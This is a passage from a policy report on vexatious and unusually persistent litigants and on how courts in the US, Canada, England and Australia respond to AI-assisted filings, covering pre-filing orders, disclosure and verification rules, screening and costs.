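|---|---|---|
| Average time involved with the office | 35 months | 8.3 months |
| Complaint resolved by the time the case closed | 23% | 87% |
| Sent more than ten letters | 60% | 9% |
| Misused legal terms | 42% | 2% |
| Wanted compensation | 61% | 58% |
| Wanted retribution, such as a dismissal or prosecution | 43% | 11% |
| First response to the complaint was reasonable, in the staff's view | 53% | 46% |

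The two groups were about equally likely to want money, but the persistent group was much more likely to also want punishment or public recognition. An ombudsman cannot provide either, and a civil court rarely can. Someone who wants a manager prosecuted may therefore still be dissatisfied after winning damages.

The researchers had hoped to find that rude or careless handling at the start turned ordinary complainants into persistent ones, because offices could then prevent it. They found no difference in how the two groups had first been treated. But they relied on complaints staff to judge how other officials had behaved, and half of the persistent group had threatened those staff by telephone or in person. The complainants might have described their treatment differently.

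Pal, a doctor, similarly objected in a letter, *In defence of complainants* (2004), that nobody had independently checked the complaints, so readers could not know how many were justified. Mullen answered in *Author's reply* (2004) that Pal had misunderstood the study's purpose, methods and conclusions. Pal's point still limits what the study can show about merit. Even the staff thought that only 31% of the persistent group had suffered no substantial loss.

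Two of the researchers later wrote, in *Vexatious Litigants and Unusually Persistent Complainants and Petitioners* (Mullen and Lester, 2006), that the original grievance is almost always based on some real injustice. They describe a businessman who found minor irregularities in his mortgage documents. When the bank rejected his complaint, he went to the banking ombudsman, stopped paying the mortgage and sued. Over the next few years, he came to blame the judges, his wife, the police and the secret services, and lost his business and his marriage. He came to the psychiatrists' clinic after making bomb threats. The clinic's patients are an extreme group, since most came by court order after threats or violence, but his growing list of enemies resembles the escalation in many court files.

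Lester and colleagues also thought that a complaint's appearance could serve as an early warning. In the persistent group, 57% used three or more kinds of emphasis, such as capital letters, repeated underlining and notes in the margins, compared with 11% of the others. Complaints written with a chatbot lack most of these signs. Chatbots also help ordinary litigants write at a length and with a legal vocabulary that used to be unusual, so an office that still relied on those signs would miss some persistent people and suspect many others.

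### How much a few people file

Staff at Australian complaint agencies told Mullen and Lester that they estimated a fraction of 1% of complainants used between 15% and 30% of the agencies' resources. If 0.5% of complainants took up 20% of an agency's time, each would use about 50 times as much as the average for other complainants.

Available counts from courts and tribunals also show that a few people can account for a great deal of litigation. In 2011, Lawyers Weekly identified six litigants in Massachusetts who had together made 464 complaints, appeals and other requests. A judge there later noted seven prisoners who had filed 709 lawsuits and appeals, or about 100 each.

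In a rare comparison of success rates, the Dutch study *Complaints against health professionals regarding patients’ suicidal thoughts and behaviours* found that ten people who had each brought at least two disciplinary cases were 11% of complainants but made 29% of the complaints. Tribunals upheld seven of their 74 complaints (about 10%), compared with 24% on average.

In Alaska, a woman named Lewis filed 71 federal cases in a year, according to Alaska News' *Federal judge moves to restrict filings by plaintiff who brought 71 lawsuits* (2026). Before chatbots, the average federal court in Shah and Levy's data received about 61 new self-represented cases per quarter. There is no indication that Lewis used AI.

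### Federal pre-filing orders

US federal judges can restrict a litigant under the All Writs Act, a statute that lets courts issue the orders they need to protect their own work. A defendant can also request a restriction as a sanction under Rule 11. In Alaska and other western states, judges follow four steps from *De Long v. Hennessey*, a 1990 appeals court decision. Judge Sharon Gleason applied them to Lewis in August 2026:

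- **Notice:** Gleason gave Lewis 30 days to explain why the court should not restrict her.
- **A record:** Gleason set out the history of Lewis's cases. Lewis had filed 63 of them between September 9 and November 14, 2025, and another judge had dismissed 60 of those at screening.
- **A finding of abuse:** She found the filings frivolous and harassing, because they repeatedly named people and agencies that Lewis could not sue. Lewis had sued the Air Force more than 45 times, partly over claims that it harassed her with stolen military technology.
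- **A narrow order:** Under the proposed order, the court would review each new document before accepting it. The restriction would apply only in Alaska's federal court.

Other federal appeals courts use different tests. In *Cromer v. Kraft Foods* (2004), for example, the appeals court for several southeastern states told judges to consider whether a milder sanction would be enough.

An order can also be limited to a single subject. In July 2026, a federal judge in Los Angeles required Vivek Shah, who had brought a series of suits under California's privacy law, to get permission before filing more digital privacy claims there. The order leaves him free to sue over other matters, such as an unpaid debt or a car accident. He has appealed, according to *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (Mohamed and Curran, 2026).

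A narrow order protects valid claims but is easier to avoid. *The Vexatious Litigant Problem* (2024), a student article in the *Houston Law Review*, describes the lawsuits of Neiman Nix, a former professional baseball player whose company sold health supplements. Major League Baseball investigated the company in 2013 over a banned substance. Nix and his company filed nine lawsuits in four states, sometimes without lawyers. A federal court in California ordered them to pay $137,446 and later barred Nix from filing more claims about the substance in its district without permission. He then filed a 100-page complaint in Texas against 45 defendants.

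The Texas judge also limited the restriction to one district. On appeal, the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, extended it to every court in its territory. The article argues that courts should do this more often and, in some cases, restrict filings in state courts too. That would have saved Nix's opponents a good deal of money. But a judge in one state would be limiting access to courts whose laws and cases he does not know, and a self-represented person would find it hard to challenge an overly broad order.

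### State laws that count lost cases

Under California's statute, vexatious litigants include anyone who, within seven years and without a lawyer, has lost at least five cases outside small claims court or left that many pending for two years without good reason, according to San Joaquin County Superior Court's *Vexatious Litigants*. The term also covers anyone who repeatedly tries to reopen a lost case against the same defendant or, in the provision most relevant to chatbots, repeatedly files meritless motions in a single case.

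Suppose the warehouse worker loses one lawsuit but files 40 hopeless motions along the way. A judge could declare her vexatious because of the motions, even though she has lost far fewer than five cases. If she has no reasonable chance of winning, her employer could then ask the judge to make her post security, which is money set aside to cover the employer's costs. The judge could also require her to get permission before starting new cases.

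The statute is less useful when the persistent litigant is the defendant. Daily Journal's *How frivolous filings drain public resources* (2025) describes this as a gap that hurts cities and other public bodies, since the law concentrates on abusive plaintiffs. The gap also matters for pseudolaw, because people often use pseudolegal theories to resist a foreclosure or debt claim.

Few Californians are subject to these orders. According to an old NBC San Diego report, the state's list had 1,444 people on it, 147 of them from San Diego. North Dakota publishes the details of its orders. A 2017 order listed in North Dakota Courts' *Roster of Vexatious Litigants* (2026) bars Timothy Betz from filing new documents in existing cases in the state's courts without a judge's permission, unless he has a lawyer.

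Florida broadened its vexatious litigant law in July 2025, before most of its AI cases. Judges deciding whether someone is a vexatious litigant can now consider the past seven years of cases instead of five, and can count family, small claims and out-of-state cases, according to an analysis by the Florida Legislature. A defendant can ask the judge to require security from the plaintiff. The lawsuit pauses until the judge rules on that request, so the defendant doesn't have to answer new motions while waiting. Under the statute, the clerk of the state supreme court keeps a registry of people under pre-filing orders.

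### Graded orders in England and broader laws in Australia

English judges can restrict litigants more gradually. *AI, litigants in person and the rise of 'legal spam'* (2026), an article by the law firm DWF, describes three levels of civil restraint order, which restrict people who have made claims or applications that were "totally without merit".

| Order | Usual basis | What needs permission |
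|---|---|---|
| Limited | Two or more meritless applications | Further applications in the same case |
| Extended | Persistent meritless claims or applications | Claims and applications on related matters in specified courts |
| General | Persistence that an extended order would not control | Claims and applications in any of the civil courts it covers |

When an English judge strikes out a claim as totally without merit, the judge must record that finding and consider a restraint order at the same time. The next judge can then use that record instead of reconstructing it from old files. The Attorney General's 1896 power to act against persistent litigants survives in a later statute, but opponents and judges do not need to wait for the government to use it.

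In Australia, Queensland (2005) and New South Wales (2008) replaced older laws with Vexatious Proceedings Acts. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Vexatious proceedings* is a guide for judges on the New South Wales Act. Both Acts apply to people who have "frequently" brought vexatious cases, an easier standard to meet than the old "habitually and persistently", and both let judges count cases from elsewhere in Australia. Queensland also treats an application to cancel a restriction as a separate court proceeding, according to Stonegate Legal's *Vexatious Litigant under the Vexatious Proceedings Act 2005*. Otherwise, a restricted person could replace lawsuits with repeated requests to lift the order.

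Canadian courts have similar powers and can also restrict conduct other than filing. In June 2026, a Superior Court judge found a personal injury plaintiff's persistent appeals and other behavior vexatious and ordered him to stop emailing the defense lawyers and court staff (Carolino, 2026, *Superior Court orders personal injury plaintiff to stop emailing defence counsel*). Such an order can spare an opponent a lot of correspondence that counts of filings leave out.

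### How early should a judge step in?

Alberta's courts have disagreed over whether a judge should wait for a pattern of abuse before restricting a litigant. The province's statute targets people who have persistently misused the courts. In *Unrau v. National Dental Examining Board* (2019), Justice Rooke, who had written *Meads*, relied on the court's inherent power to control its own proceedings. He preferred to ask whether someone was likely to misuse the courts in the future, which would allow a judge to act after one bad case.

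The next year, in *Jonsson v. Lymer*, Alberta's Court of Appeal rejected that approach. It held that judges should not use their general power to avoid the statute's safeguards. It regarded limiting access to the courts as a serious step that should go no further than the problem requires.

Rooke's position is strongest for predictable litigants. A man who claims that his name in capital letters is a separate person, and bills the judge for using it, will probably try something similar soon. If the court waits until he has done it five times before restricting him, five opponents have to pay lawyers to answer him.

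Unusual persistence is rare, so even a good warning sign mostly picks out the wrong people. Suppose 1% of complainants become unusually persistent, which is slightly above the Australian agencies' estimate. Among 1,000 complainants, the heavy use of emphasis that Lester and colleagues measured would identify about 6 of the 10 persistent ones, but also about 109 of the other 990. About 95% of the people identified would therefore never have become persistent. Judges know much more about a litigant than his use of emphasis, so their predictions should be better than this, but they would still restrict some people who were about to stop.

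Those people may later have a good claim. FindLaw points out that frequent filers can have their rights violated like anyone else, and that separating their valid claims from the rest is expensive. An immigrant who filed several hopeless motions about a parking fine could need a court the following year to stop an illegal eviction. A pre-filing order would not bar that case, but it would add a delay and another document to get right.

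England's graded system is probably the best compromise. A limited order after two meritless applications does little harm if the judge is wrong about the person, because it affects only one case, and a judge can impose a broader order if the behavior continues. This works better for chatbot users than counting lost lawsuits, since a person can now produce dozens of motions before losing even one case.

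### Restrictions on people who file with AI

Judges have begun to restrict litigants partly because of how they use AI.

| Litigant | What he or she filed | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Gutierrez (Florida) | Appeals in a probate dispute, with misuse of AI | No further filings about the dispute unless a Florida lawyer reviews and signs them |
| Saxena (Nevada, May 2025) | A second request to reconsider a dismissal, apparently with more AI text than the first | No further documents in the case |
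| Avery (Florida, May 2026) | Appeal papers that included AI fabrications | No further filings without a Florida lawyer's signature |
| Sauve (Minnesota) | A lawsuit with 50 additional filings | The court will shred further filings |
| Jones (Florida, November 2026) | More than 70 documents, many written with AI | No further filings in his case without a Florida lawyer's signature |

The Nevada order, reported in Mealey's *Judge Finds More Likely Uses Of AI, Denies Reconsideration* (2025), closed one finished case to new documents. This restricts Saxena much less than a pre-filing order would, so the judge did not have to decide whether he was a vexatious litigant in general.

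Donald Sauve's case shows how a chatbot can enlarge a dispute without strengthening the claim. After his divorce, he sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge for $275,000. A federal court dismissed his first, handwritten complaint for lack of jurisdiction in less than a month. Three months later, he filed an AI-assisted version, which included a "Case Law Synthesis" of decisions that supposedly supported him, The Decoder reports.

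Judge Schiltz dismissed the second case too and ordered that any further filings from Sauve be "shredded without any additional notice". He wrote that a plaintiff cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents" on a court and expect it to find an argument in them. Shredding saves more time than a permission system because nobody has to evaluate the documents, but it is riskier because a valid request would be destroyed with the rest. The risk is small if the order covers only the dismissed case, but Sauve could then file a new case. He told the New York Times that he plans to use AI to produce "SCOTUS-grade" filings, meaning good enough for the Supreme Court.

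Florida's appeal courts have gone furthest in requiring a lawyer's signature. RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong* describes the orders against Gutierrez and Avery. According to a later Florida appeal opinion, *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), AI fabrications were only part of the reason for Avery's ban. The November order concerned Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction, who had been filing documents in a trial court since April 2025. The judges wrote that "abusive AI filing poses a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice", as Hill reported in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (2026).

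Jones filed about four documents a month, far fewer than the most prolific chatbot users, so the number alone does not explain the ban. He had also been a lawyer and should have known what a proper filing requires. The same requirement for a lawyer's signature would be harsher for an ordinary litigant. Someone who needs a judge's permission to file can still bring a good claim without a lawyer. A lawyer's signature takes the court almost no effort to check, but a person who represents himself because no lawyer will take his case cannot get one. If he is the defendant, he may be unable to respond at all.

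Justice Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal took a different approach in October 2026, in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v. Gerber*, by warning litigants in general that judges may be too busy to explain fully why an argument written by AI has no basis, as Mach reports. A self-represented party had told her that he used AI to prepare his arguments. She did not identify any invented cases in them or declare him vexatious. She described a growing number of long, aggressive and sometimes incomprehensible submissions, and suspected that AI had written at least some of them.

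Unlike pre-filing orders, shorter explanations can be used with anyone, including a person who has never sued before. They also save time immediately. But a litigant who gets two sentences in reply to 40 pages may conclude that nobody read his filing, especially if he wants recognition as much as money. The judge may also have missed a valid point among the irrelevant ones, and a brief ruling makes that mistake harder to detect.

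### Late, local and costly to make

A judge can make a pre-filing order only after a litigant has abused the courts, so much of the damage has already happened. Lewis filed her first 63 cases in about ten weeks. Gleason proposed a restriction more than nine months later, after Lewis had filed eight more suits and over 60 motions to reopen old cases. In the Nix litigation, more than four years passed before any court imposed a sanction.

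The restriction usually applies only in the court that imposed it. Lewis had also filed numerous cases in Alaska's state courts, which Gleason's order would not cover. In September 2025, a Florida appeal court barred a man named Arce from filing in connection with one family case, and in December it barred him from filing anything without a lawyer. He had also been filing about the same family dispute in the Florida Supreme Court, which had to go through its own process to sanction him in 2026.

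A clerk who searches a list for an exact match could also miss a litigant who files under a variant of their name. Lewis filed most of her cases under a hyphenated version of her surname. Mullen and Lester reported in 2006 that websites already explained how to get around vexatious litigant orders. A chatbot could tailor such advice to the wording of a particular order.

An order also creates work after a judge has made it. Gleason's 2018 *Vexatious Litigant Order and Order of Dismissal* restricted Donald Tangwall, whose lawsuits across the United States went back more than twenty years. In the summer of 2024, she had to rule on four more documents that he had tried to file (*Tangwall v. Bankruptcy Trustee Larry Compton*, U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska, 2024). British Columbia's Court of Appeal likewise had to issue a ruling in November 2026 refusing a declared vexatious litigant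 permission to continue a case against General Motors (*Recently Released Judgments*, 2026).

The effort can still be worthwhile. Suppose an order takes a judge and staff 15 hours to prepare and cuts the time they spend on each later filing from two hours to half an hour. The court makes up the 15 hours after ten filings. Someone who wrote by hand might have taken a year to file that many, but a person with a chatbot can do it in a week or two, so AI makes each order start saving time sooner. Opponents benefit even more, because they generally do not have to respond until a judge allows the filing.

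But restricting the most prolific litigants would do little to slow the growth in new cases. In Cohen-Sasson's data, about four in five AI-flagged complaints came from first-time filers, who have no history of abuse for a judge to cite.

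## Court rules on AI use, screening and costs

Pre-filing orders do not affect people who have never sued before, so courts also need rules that apply from a person's first filing. Since 2023, many courts have adopted rules on using AI to prepare court papers. These rules take five main approaches.

| Approach | Example | Status | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Federal court in northern Texas | In force since September 3, 2024 | Readers cannot tell which briefs need extra checking |
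| Verification | Florida's state courts | In force since June 15, 2026 | Invented or wrongly cited authorities |
| Warning | Federal court in central Georgia | Undated notice | Litigants do not know that chatbots make mistakes |
| Ban | One federal judge in northern Ohio | Undated order | AI errors of every kind, if people obey |
| No required disclosure | New York's state courts | In force since June 1, 2026 | Extra duties that fall only on AI users |

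Warnings are the most common approach in the United States. The law firm Ropes & Gray tracks American court orders and rulings on AI. One version of its list had 506 entries that suggested caution, 204 that required disclosure or verification, and 5 that prohibited AI. Many entries are rulings about one litigant rather than general rules. Most Canadian courts and tribunals have no AI policy. *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found none at 167, disclosure requirements at 19, and bans on some use of AI at 6.

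### Disclosing AI use

The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) requires anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a brief to disclose this on the first page. The judge can then ask which parts involved AI. A party who leaves out the disclosure certifies that AI prepared no part of the brief. A litigant who used a chatbot and left out the disclosure because she didn't know the rule has therefore made a false statement to the court, even if all her citations are correct.

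In October 2025, Judge Ed Kinkeade sanctioned a Dallas lawyer for breaking the rule on disclosing generative AI use, in a case that did not depend on fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025).

A Texas AI disclosure rule covers briefs, which are written legal arguments, but not complaints. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) describes a self-represented man who sued a credit union for breach of contract. The judge held that he could not have broken the rule even if AI had written his amended complaint, and let the claim proceed.

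If a document prepared for a case in Canada's Federal Court contains AI-generated content, its first paragraph must include a declaration covering either the whole document or particular paragraphs. The court introduced its policy in December 2023 and updated it the following May in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024). Sookman (2023), a Canadian technology lawyer, objected that the original version was too broad and could discourage people from using innovative legal tools.

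Ten months after the first notice, the court's judges went on YouTube to address lawyers and litigants who were failing to disclose AI use, according to Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube*. People have a reason not to disclose it if they think a judge will trust them less for it. Macintosh Zheng recommends that courts promise not to hold a disclosure against the person who makes it.

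Courts also disagree about what to do when someone omits a required AI certification. Mealey's *Pro Se Plaintiffs' Failure To Comply With AI Certifications Nets Different Results* (2025) compares two federal cases, from Georgia and North Carolina. One court struck a self-represented plaintiff's motion for summary judgment. The other refused to strike a filing, reasoning that the requirement exists to protect the court and is not for opponents to use against the filer.

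Disclosure will become less useful as AI use spreads, because it doesn't help a judge decide which documents to check if nearly every litigant makes the same disclosure. Most complaints by self-represented litigants in Santa Clara County already show signs of AI drafting.

### Verifying that authorities exist

Several of Florida's judicial circuits had required people to disclose AI use, each in its own way. The state's Supreme Court wanted a single statewide rule, and it chose to require verification instead of disclosure. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), everyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to both lawyers and self-represented people. A judge can punish a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal,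 after giving the signer a chance to respond.

A separate order issued the same day bars lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026), from Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit, records that one circuit had withdrawn its order by June 1.

The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to prove that AI was involved. An invented case breaks the rule whether a chatbot, a template seller or the litigant made it up. A signer promises only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief" that there are good grounds for a document, but the promise about authorities has no such qualification. If that promise is read literally, even an honest mistake breaks it, though the judge can choose not to impose a penalty. The rule does not define "accurately cited", so it is unclear whether it covers a real case that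 a chatbot has misdescribed.

Ontario's rules similarly require a certificate of authenticity with every factum (the Canadian term for a written argument), whether or not AI helped write it.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides many small civil disputes, adopted its own rules on false material on February 1, 2026. Rule 8.3 in its *CRT Standard Rules effective February 1, 2026* (2026) prohibits nonexistent cases and laws in arguments, and false evidence, including evidence that AI created or altered. The tribunal does not usually order compensation for time spent on a case, but another rule lets it order someone who misled it with such material to compensate the opponent for that time. This could help an opponent who has no lawyer and therefore no legal bill to recover.

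### Warnings and bans

The US District Court for the Middle District of Georgia's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* urges self-represented people to be cautious with tools like ChatGPT and quotes the promises they already make under Rule 11. It adds that a judge could dismiss their lawsuit for breaking those promises. A judge elsewhere in Georgia did this in April 2025 to a self-represented woman who had cited fake cases in her lawsuit against Walmart. The judge chose dismissal partly because the woman was too poor for a fine to make sense, according to Ropes & Gray.

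Someone who has never used a legal database may not know how to act on a warning. Canada's Social Security Tribunal gives more practical advice, telling people to search for each case in a legal database and explaining that a case they cannot find may not exist. British Columbia's Property Assessment Appeal Board tells people to correct an error as soon as they discover it. Macintosh Zheng found that almost no other Canadian policy explains what to do after discovering an error. Courts could give every new litigant this kind of advice at little cost.

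Bans are rarer and much harder to enforce. Judge Christopher Boyko, in *Court’s Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, prohibits lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI to prepare any filing in his cases. He exempts information from legal databases and search engines such as Google. But search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and the barrister in *Ayinde* said she might have relied on one without realizing it. Magistrate Judge Jonathan Greenberg of the same court therefore includes these summaries in his own ban, *Order on the Use of Generative AI and Shadow Counsel*.

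Greenberg also forbids lawyers to help with a case without disclosing it. A litigant would therefore have to disclose even inexpensive help, such as the $150 polish by a lawyer that the Reddit post on immigration suits recommended.

Other courts ban only some uses. According to Yeary (2026), the federal court in western North Carolina requires a certificate that nobody used AI for research, except for AI built into traditional legal research tools. That exception is lenient, since those tools have also produced fabricated citations.

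A judge cannot reliably tell who has broken a ban, because AI detectors have proved unreliable on legal writing. A ban would therefore deprive honest litigants of AI's help without catching most of the dishonest ones. People who struggle to write legal English would lose the most. Some legal scholars similarly worry that judges' AI orders may discourage self-represented people from using AI at all, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

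### New York, England and New South Wales

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) rejects both bans on AI and mandatory disclosure of its use, on the grounds that people are already responsible for what they submit, whatever tools they used. The statewide policy lets individual judges decide whether to adopt a rule on AI and encourages them to use a model text. Under the model text, anyone who uses AI must check the document for fabricated material, and their signature certifies that they did so.

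England is still deciding whether lawyers must declare their use of AI in court documents. A working group of the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, published an interim report on February 17, 2026, but no final report had appeared by mid-November. The interim report proposes that lawyers should not have to declare AI use in most documents, provided that a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. But lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI for witness statements prepared for trial, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) exempts tasks like transcription and spell checking.

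In the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, the working group's instructions cover only legal representatives. Litigants in person account for most of the British incidents in Matthew Lee's list of suspected AI fabrications, so the proposals would not apply to the larger group.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales also treats evidence more strictly than argument. Its practice note took effect on February 3, 2025, and the note was still current in May 2026, according to the Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026). The state's District Court adopted the note from the day it took effect, according to that court's *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024), and the Local Court followed on January 12, 2026, in its own *Practice Note*.

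KordaMentha's *Do no Harman Gen AI* (2024), written about the first version, explains that people may not use generative AI to write the content of affidavits or witness statements, and need the court's permission to use it for expert reports. A witness should report what she saw, and a chatbot asked to improve her statement could add a detail she never mentioned. That risk is a good reason for a ban, but it has little to do with the number of lawsuits.

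### Do the rules work?

The evidence on whether these rules work is thin and indirect. The Canadian judges' YouTube appearance suggests that many people ignored or misunderstood the disclosure rule, but doesn't show how many. By Macintosh Zheng's count, the number of Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations rose from more than 111 in March 2026 to 186 by early July, but the increase could have been larger without the rules.

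Researchers could use Florida to test whether court orders on AI reduce fake citations, because some of its circuits had their own orders before June 2026 and others did not. They could sample filings from both groups, before and after the statewide rule, and check the citations. If fake cases were equally common in both groups before the statewide rule, the local orders probably achieved little. The samples should include filings that no judge had criticized, because a new rule may lead judges to look harder and find more fake citations.

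Even perfect compliance with AI rules would not solve the larger problem of meritless claims. Suppose the warehouse worker whose manager was rude to everyone discloses that she used a chatbot and confirms that all 25 cases she cites exist and support her points. She has complied with the AI rules in Texas, Florida, Georgia and New York, but her discrimination claim is still hopeless. Rule 11 prohibits frivolous arguments, and people who sign filings in Florida promise that they have good grounds, but these duties are older than chatbots and hard to enforce. A ban on AI might make her write the complaint herself, but the complaint would be no stronger.

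Judges have noticed this gap. The US District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *Standing Order on the Use of Generative Artifical Intelligence* (2025) expresses concern about the "reliability, accuracy, and volume of filings". Three months after Florida's verification rule took effect, appeal judges there wrote the complaint about scattershot arguments that Wilkins reported. To reduce the work these filings create, courts need ways to end weak cases early or limit how much each person can file.

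### Screening before the defendant responds

The main federal tool is the screening of fee-waived cases under 28 U.S.C. 1915(e)(2). Judges must dismiss frivolous or malicious cases, cases that fail to state a claim, and claims for money against someone who is immune. They can do this before the defendant has to respond, so a hopeless claim may cost the defendant nothing.

An October 2025 order in *Shiflett v. Colbert*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Georgia, shows how this screening protects defendants. Michael Shiflett, a prisoner, sued prison staff and asked the court to preserve evidence and issue subpoenas. His case also fell under a separate law that requires judges to screen prisoners' suits against officials. Prisoners with a fee waiver still pay the fee in installments, and Shiflett had not yet paid his first, $24.03. The magistrate judge denied his requests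 as premature and barred anyone from delivering the complaint to the defendants or beginning discovery until the court ordered it.

Screening covers a smaller share of self-represented cases than it did before ChatGPT, because the proportion with fee waivers fell from about 42% to 36%. If a plaintiff pays the $405 filing fee, the defendant usually has to hire a lawyer and file a motion to dismiss. However, in *Fitzgerald v. First East Seventh Street Tenants Corp.* (2000), the federal appeals court in New York held that a judge may dismiss a frivolous case even when the plaintiff has paid and nobody has asked for dismissal.

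Congress could require screening for every self-represented complaint. If 64% of the 39,167 cases that self-represented plaintiffs brought in fiscal 2025 had no fee waiver, judges would have about 25,000 more complaints to screen each year. At three hours each, screening them would take 75,000 hours, the work of about 38 full-time employees across 94 districts. Defendants could save far more than the screening would cost, since a motion to dismiss often costs thousands of dollars.

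But wider screening would also lead courts to dismiss more good claims that plaintiffs had explained badly. Courts could reduce this risk by explaining what is missing and giving the plaintiff one chance to fix it. Screening also doesn't limit later motions, so a plaintiff whose complaint survives can file as many as before.

### Limits on length and number

Length limits reduce how much judges and opponents have to read. The Civil Resolution Tribunal allows each side 20,000 characters of argument per claim, or roughly 3,300 words, and gives the person who brought the claim another 10,000 to reply. Arguments about interest or expenses are limited to 500 characters. The tribunal also forbids people to submit arguments as evidence unless staff tell them to, which closes one way around the limit.

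These limits work well because the procedure also controls how many times each side can argue. The applicant submits arguments, the respondent answers and the applicant replies, with 14 days for each step. In a federal court, by contrast, a litigant who faces a 20-page limit can file five 20-page motions. A judge can prevent this by requiring permission before each motion. Some federal judges in New York already ask for a short letter before certain motions, so they can address a weak motion before anyone writes a full brief.

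Limits can also create work, because people ask for exceptions. Ropes & Gray reports that in July 2025, a self-represented plaintiff in northern Georgia asked permission to file extra pages, and her request appeared to cite an invented case. The magistrate judge did not fine her but ordered her to include an AI declaration with every future filing.

A fixed length limit can hurt someone with a complicated claim, and a person without legal training may find it harder to be brief than a lawyer would. Chatbots reduce this problem because they can easily shorten a long draft, so a length limit is fairer now than it would have been in 2020.

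### Raising the price of going to court

Lord Thomas, a former head of the English judiciary, suggested in June 2026 that courts reconsider how they charge for access. According to the Law Gazette, he told a London conference that claims from people without lawyers are a harder problem than those from law firms, because filing will cost these people nothing and courts cannot hold them to a lawyer's ethical standards.

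A higher filing fee would discourage some weak claims, but it would deter small claims more than large ones. If drafting were free and the fee rose from $405 to $2,000, someone with a $20,000 claim would need a 10% chance of winning to make suing worthwhile, while someone with a $5,000 claim would need a 40% chance. The fee would stop many people with good claims to modest sums. It would have no effect on people with a fee waiver unless courts also limited waivers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal now allows each person three waivers a year, barring extraordinary circumstances, to limit "potentially vexatious claims" (*New CRT Rules Effective February 1, 2026*, 2026).

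A fee for each motion after the first few would be better targeted. Most litigants would never pay it, but the fees would add up quickly for someone who files four motions a week. Federal courts currently charge to open a case but not for ordinary motions.

Robert Buckland, a former lord chancellor (the British minister responsible for the courts), prefers to charge people afterward for the costs they cause. In a September 2026 speech, he argued that the cost of hiring a lawyer used to limit long submissions, that AI has removed this limit, and that costs orders should replace it (So, 2026, *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation*).

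In England, the loser normally pays much of the winner's legal costs, whereas in the United States each side usually pays its own. English judges can already consider unreasonable conduct when they decide costs, so even a litigant who wins may have to pay for the time they wasted. Buckland sees no need for special AI rules. He wants judges to make clear that filing AI-generated material counts as conduct they can consider when deciding costs. He also wants them to tell litigants at the start of a case that they must check their documents and leave out repetition, and that they should expect to pay for any unreasonable expense they cause.

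Buckland acknowledges the objection that many litigants in person cannot afford a lawyer and sincerely believe what a chatbot tells them. He would treat them differently from people who keep relying on a case after learning that it does not exist. This distinction works well for fabricated citations but is harder to apply to hopeless arguments, because a litigant who is told by the other side's lawyer that her claim is bad can reasonably distrust him.

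Like fines, costs orders do little against people with no money, but a litigant who owns a house may drop a good claim because she cannot predict what a judge will consider unreasonable. Courts usually make these orders after the work is done, and the parties may then spend more money arguing about the amount.

Still, Buckland's proposal is better than a general fee increase because it charges people for what they do in a case, not for bringing one. It would be fairer with a cap for people on low incomes and a warning before any order. Judges should also base orders on wasted work rather than AI use, or litigants will have another reason to hide their use of AI.

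### Sending simple cases elsewhere

Lord Thomas also mentioned arbitrators, private decision-makers who can hear a dispute if the parties' contract provides for it. Arbitration would take cases away from the courts, but someone would have to pay the arbitrator, and a person without a lawyer may have had little say in the contract.

British Columbia's tribunal is a more promising model for small disputes. Before a tribunal member decides a case, a case manager can help narrow the claims and identify the relevant facts. The case manager could ask the warehouse worker how her manager treated everyone else, a question her chatbot missed. The tribunal then usually decides on written arguments, without a hearing.

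US federal courts could not simply copy this, because the Constitution guarantees a jury in many civil cases and a magistrate judge can decide a whole case only if both sides agree. But magistrate judges already screen complaints and manage discovery, and trained staff could help litigants narrow their claims before a judge reads them. Courts would need money for more staff, and the value of this help would depend on how many people with hopeless claims took the staff's advice.

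### What judges may do with AI

In July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that allows judges and staff to use and test AI tools. It cautions them not to delegate decisions to AI and recommends that they check its output independently. Under this guidance, a judge could ask an AI tool to find nonexistent cases cited in a motion. Individual courts can set their own policies, and some judges prohibit AI in their chambers.

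State courts have their own rules. The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) describes a policy, announced in October 2025, for AI use throughout the state's court system. AI adoption is uneven elsewhere. Saxena's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026) reports on an April 2026 conference where Yvonne Campos, a San Diego County judge, described a survey of 135 judges in the county. Only 10% to 12% responded, and several who had tried AI had given up because it produced inaccurate information.

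Judges also have a growing reason to use AI to check citations. Campos said that in March 2026 a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the parties' citations.

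## Whether chatbot makers are liable for the filings

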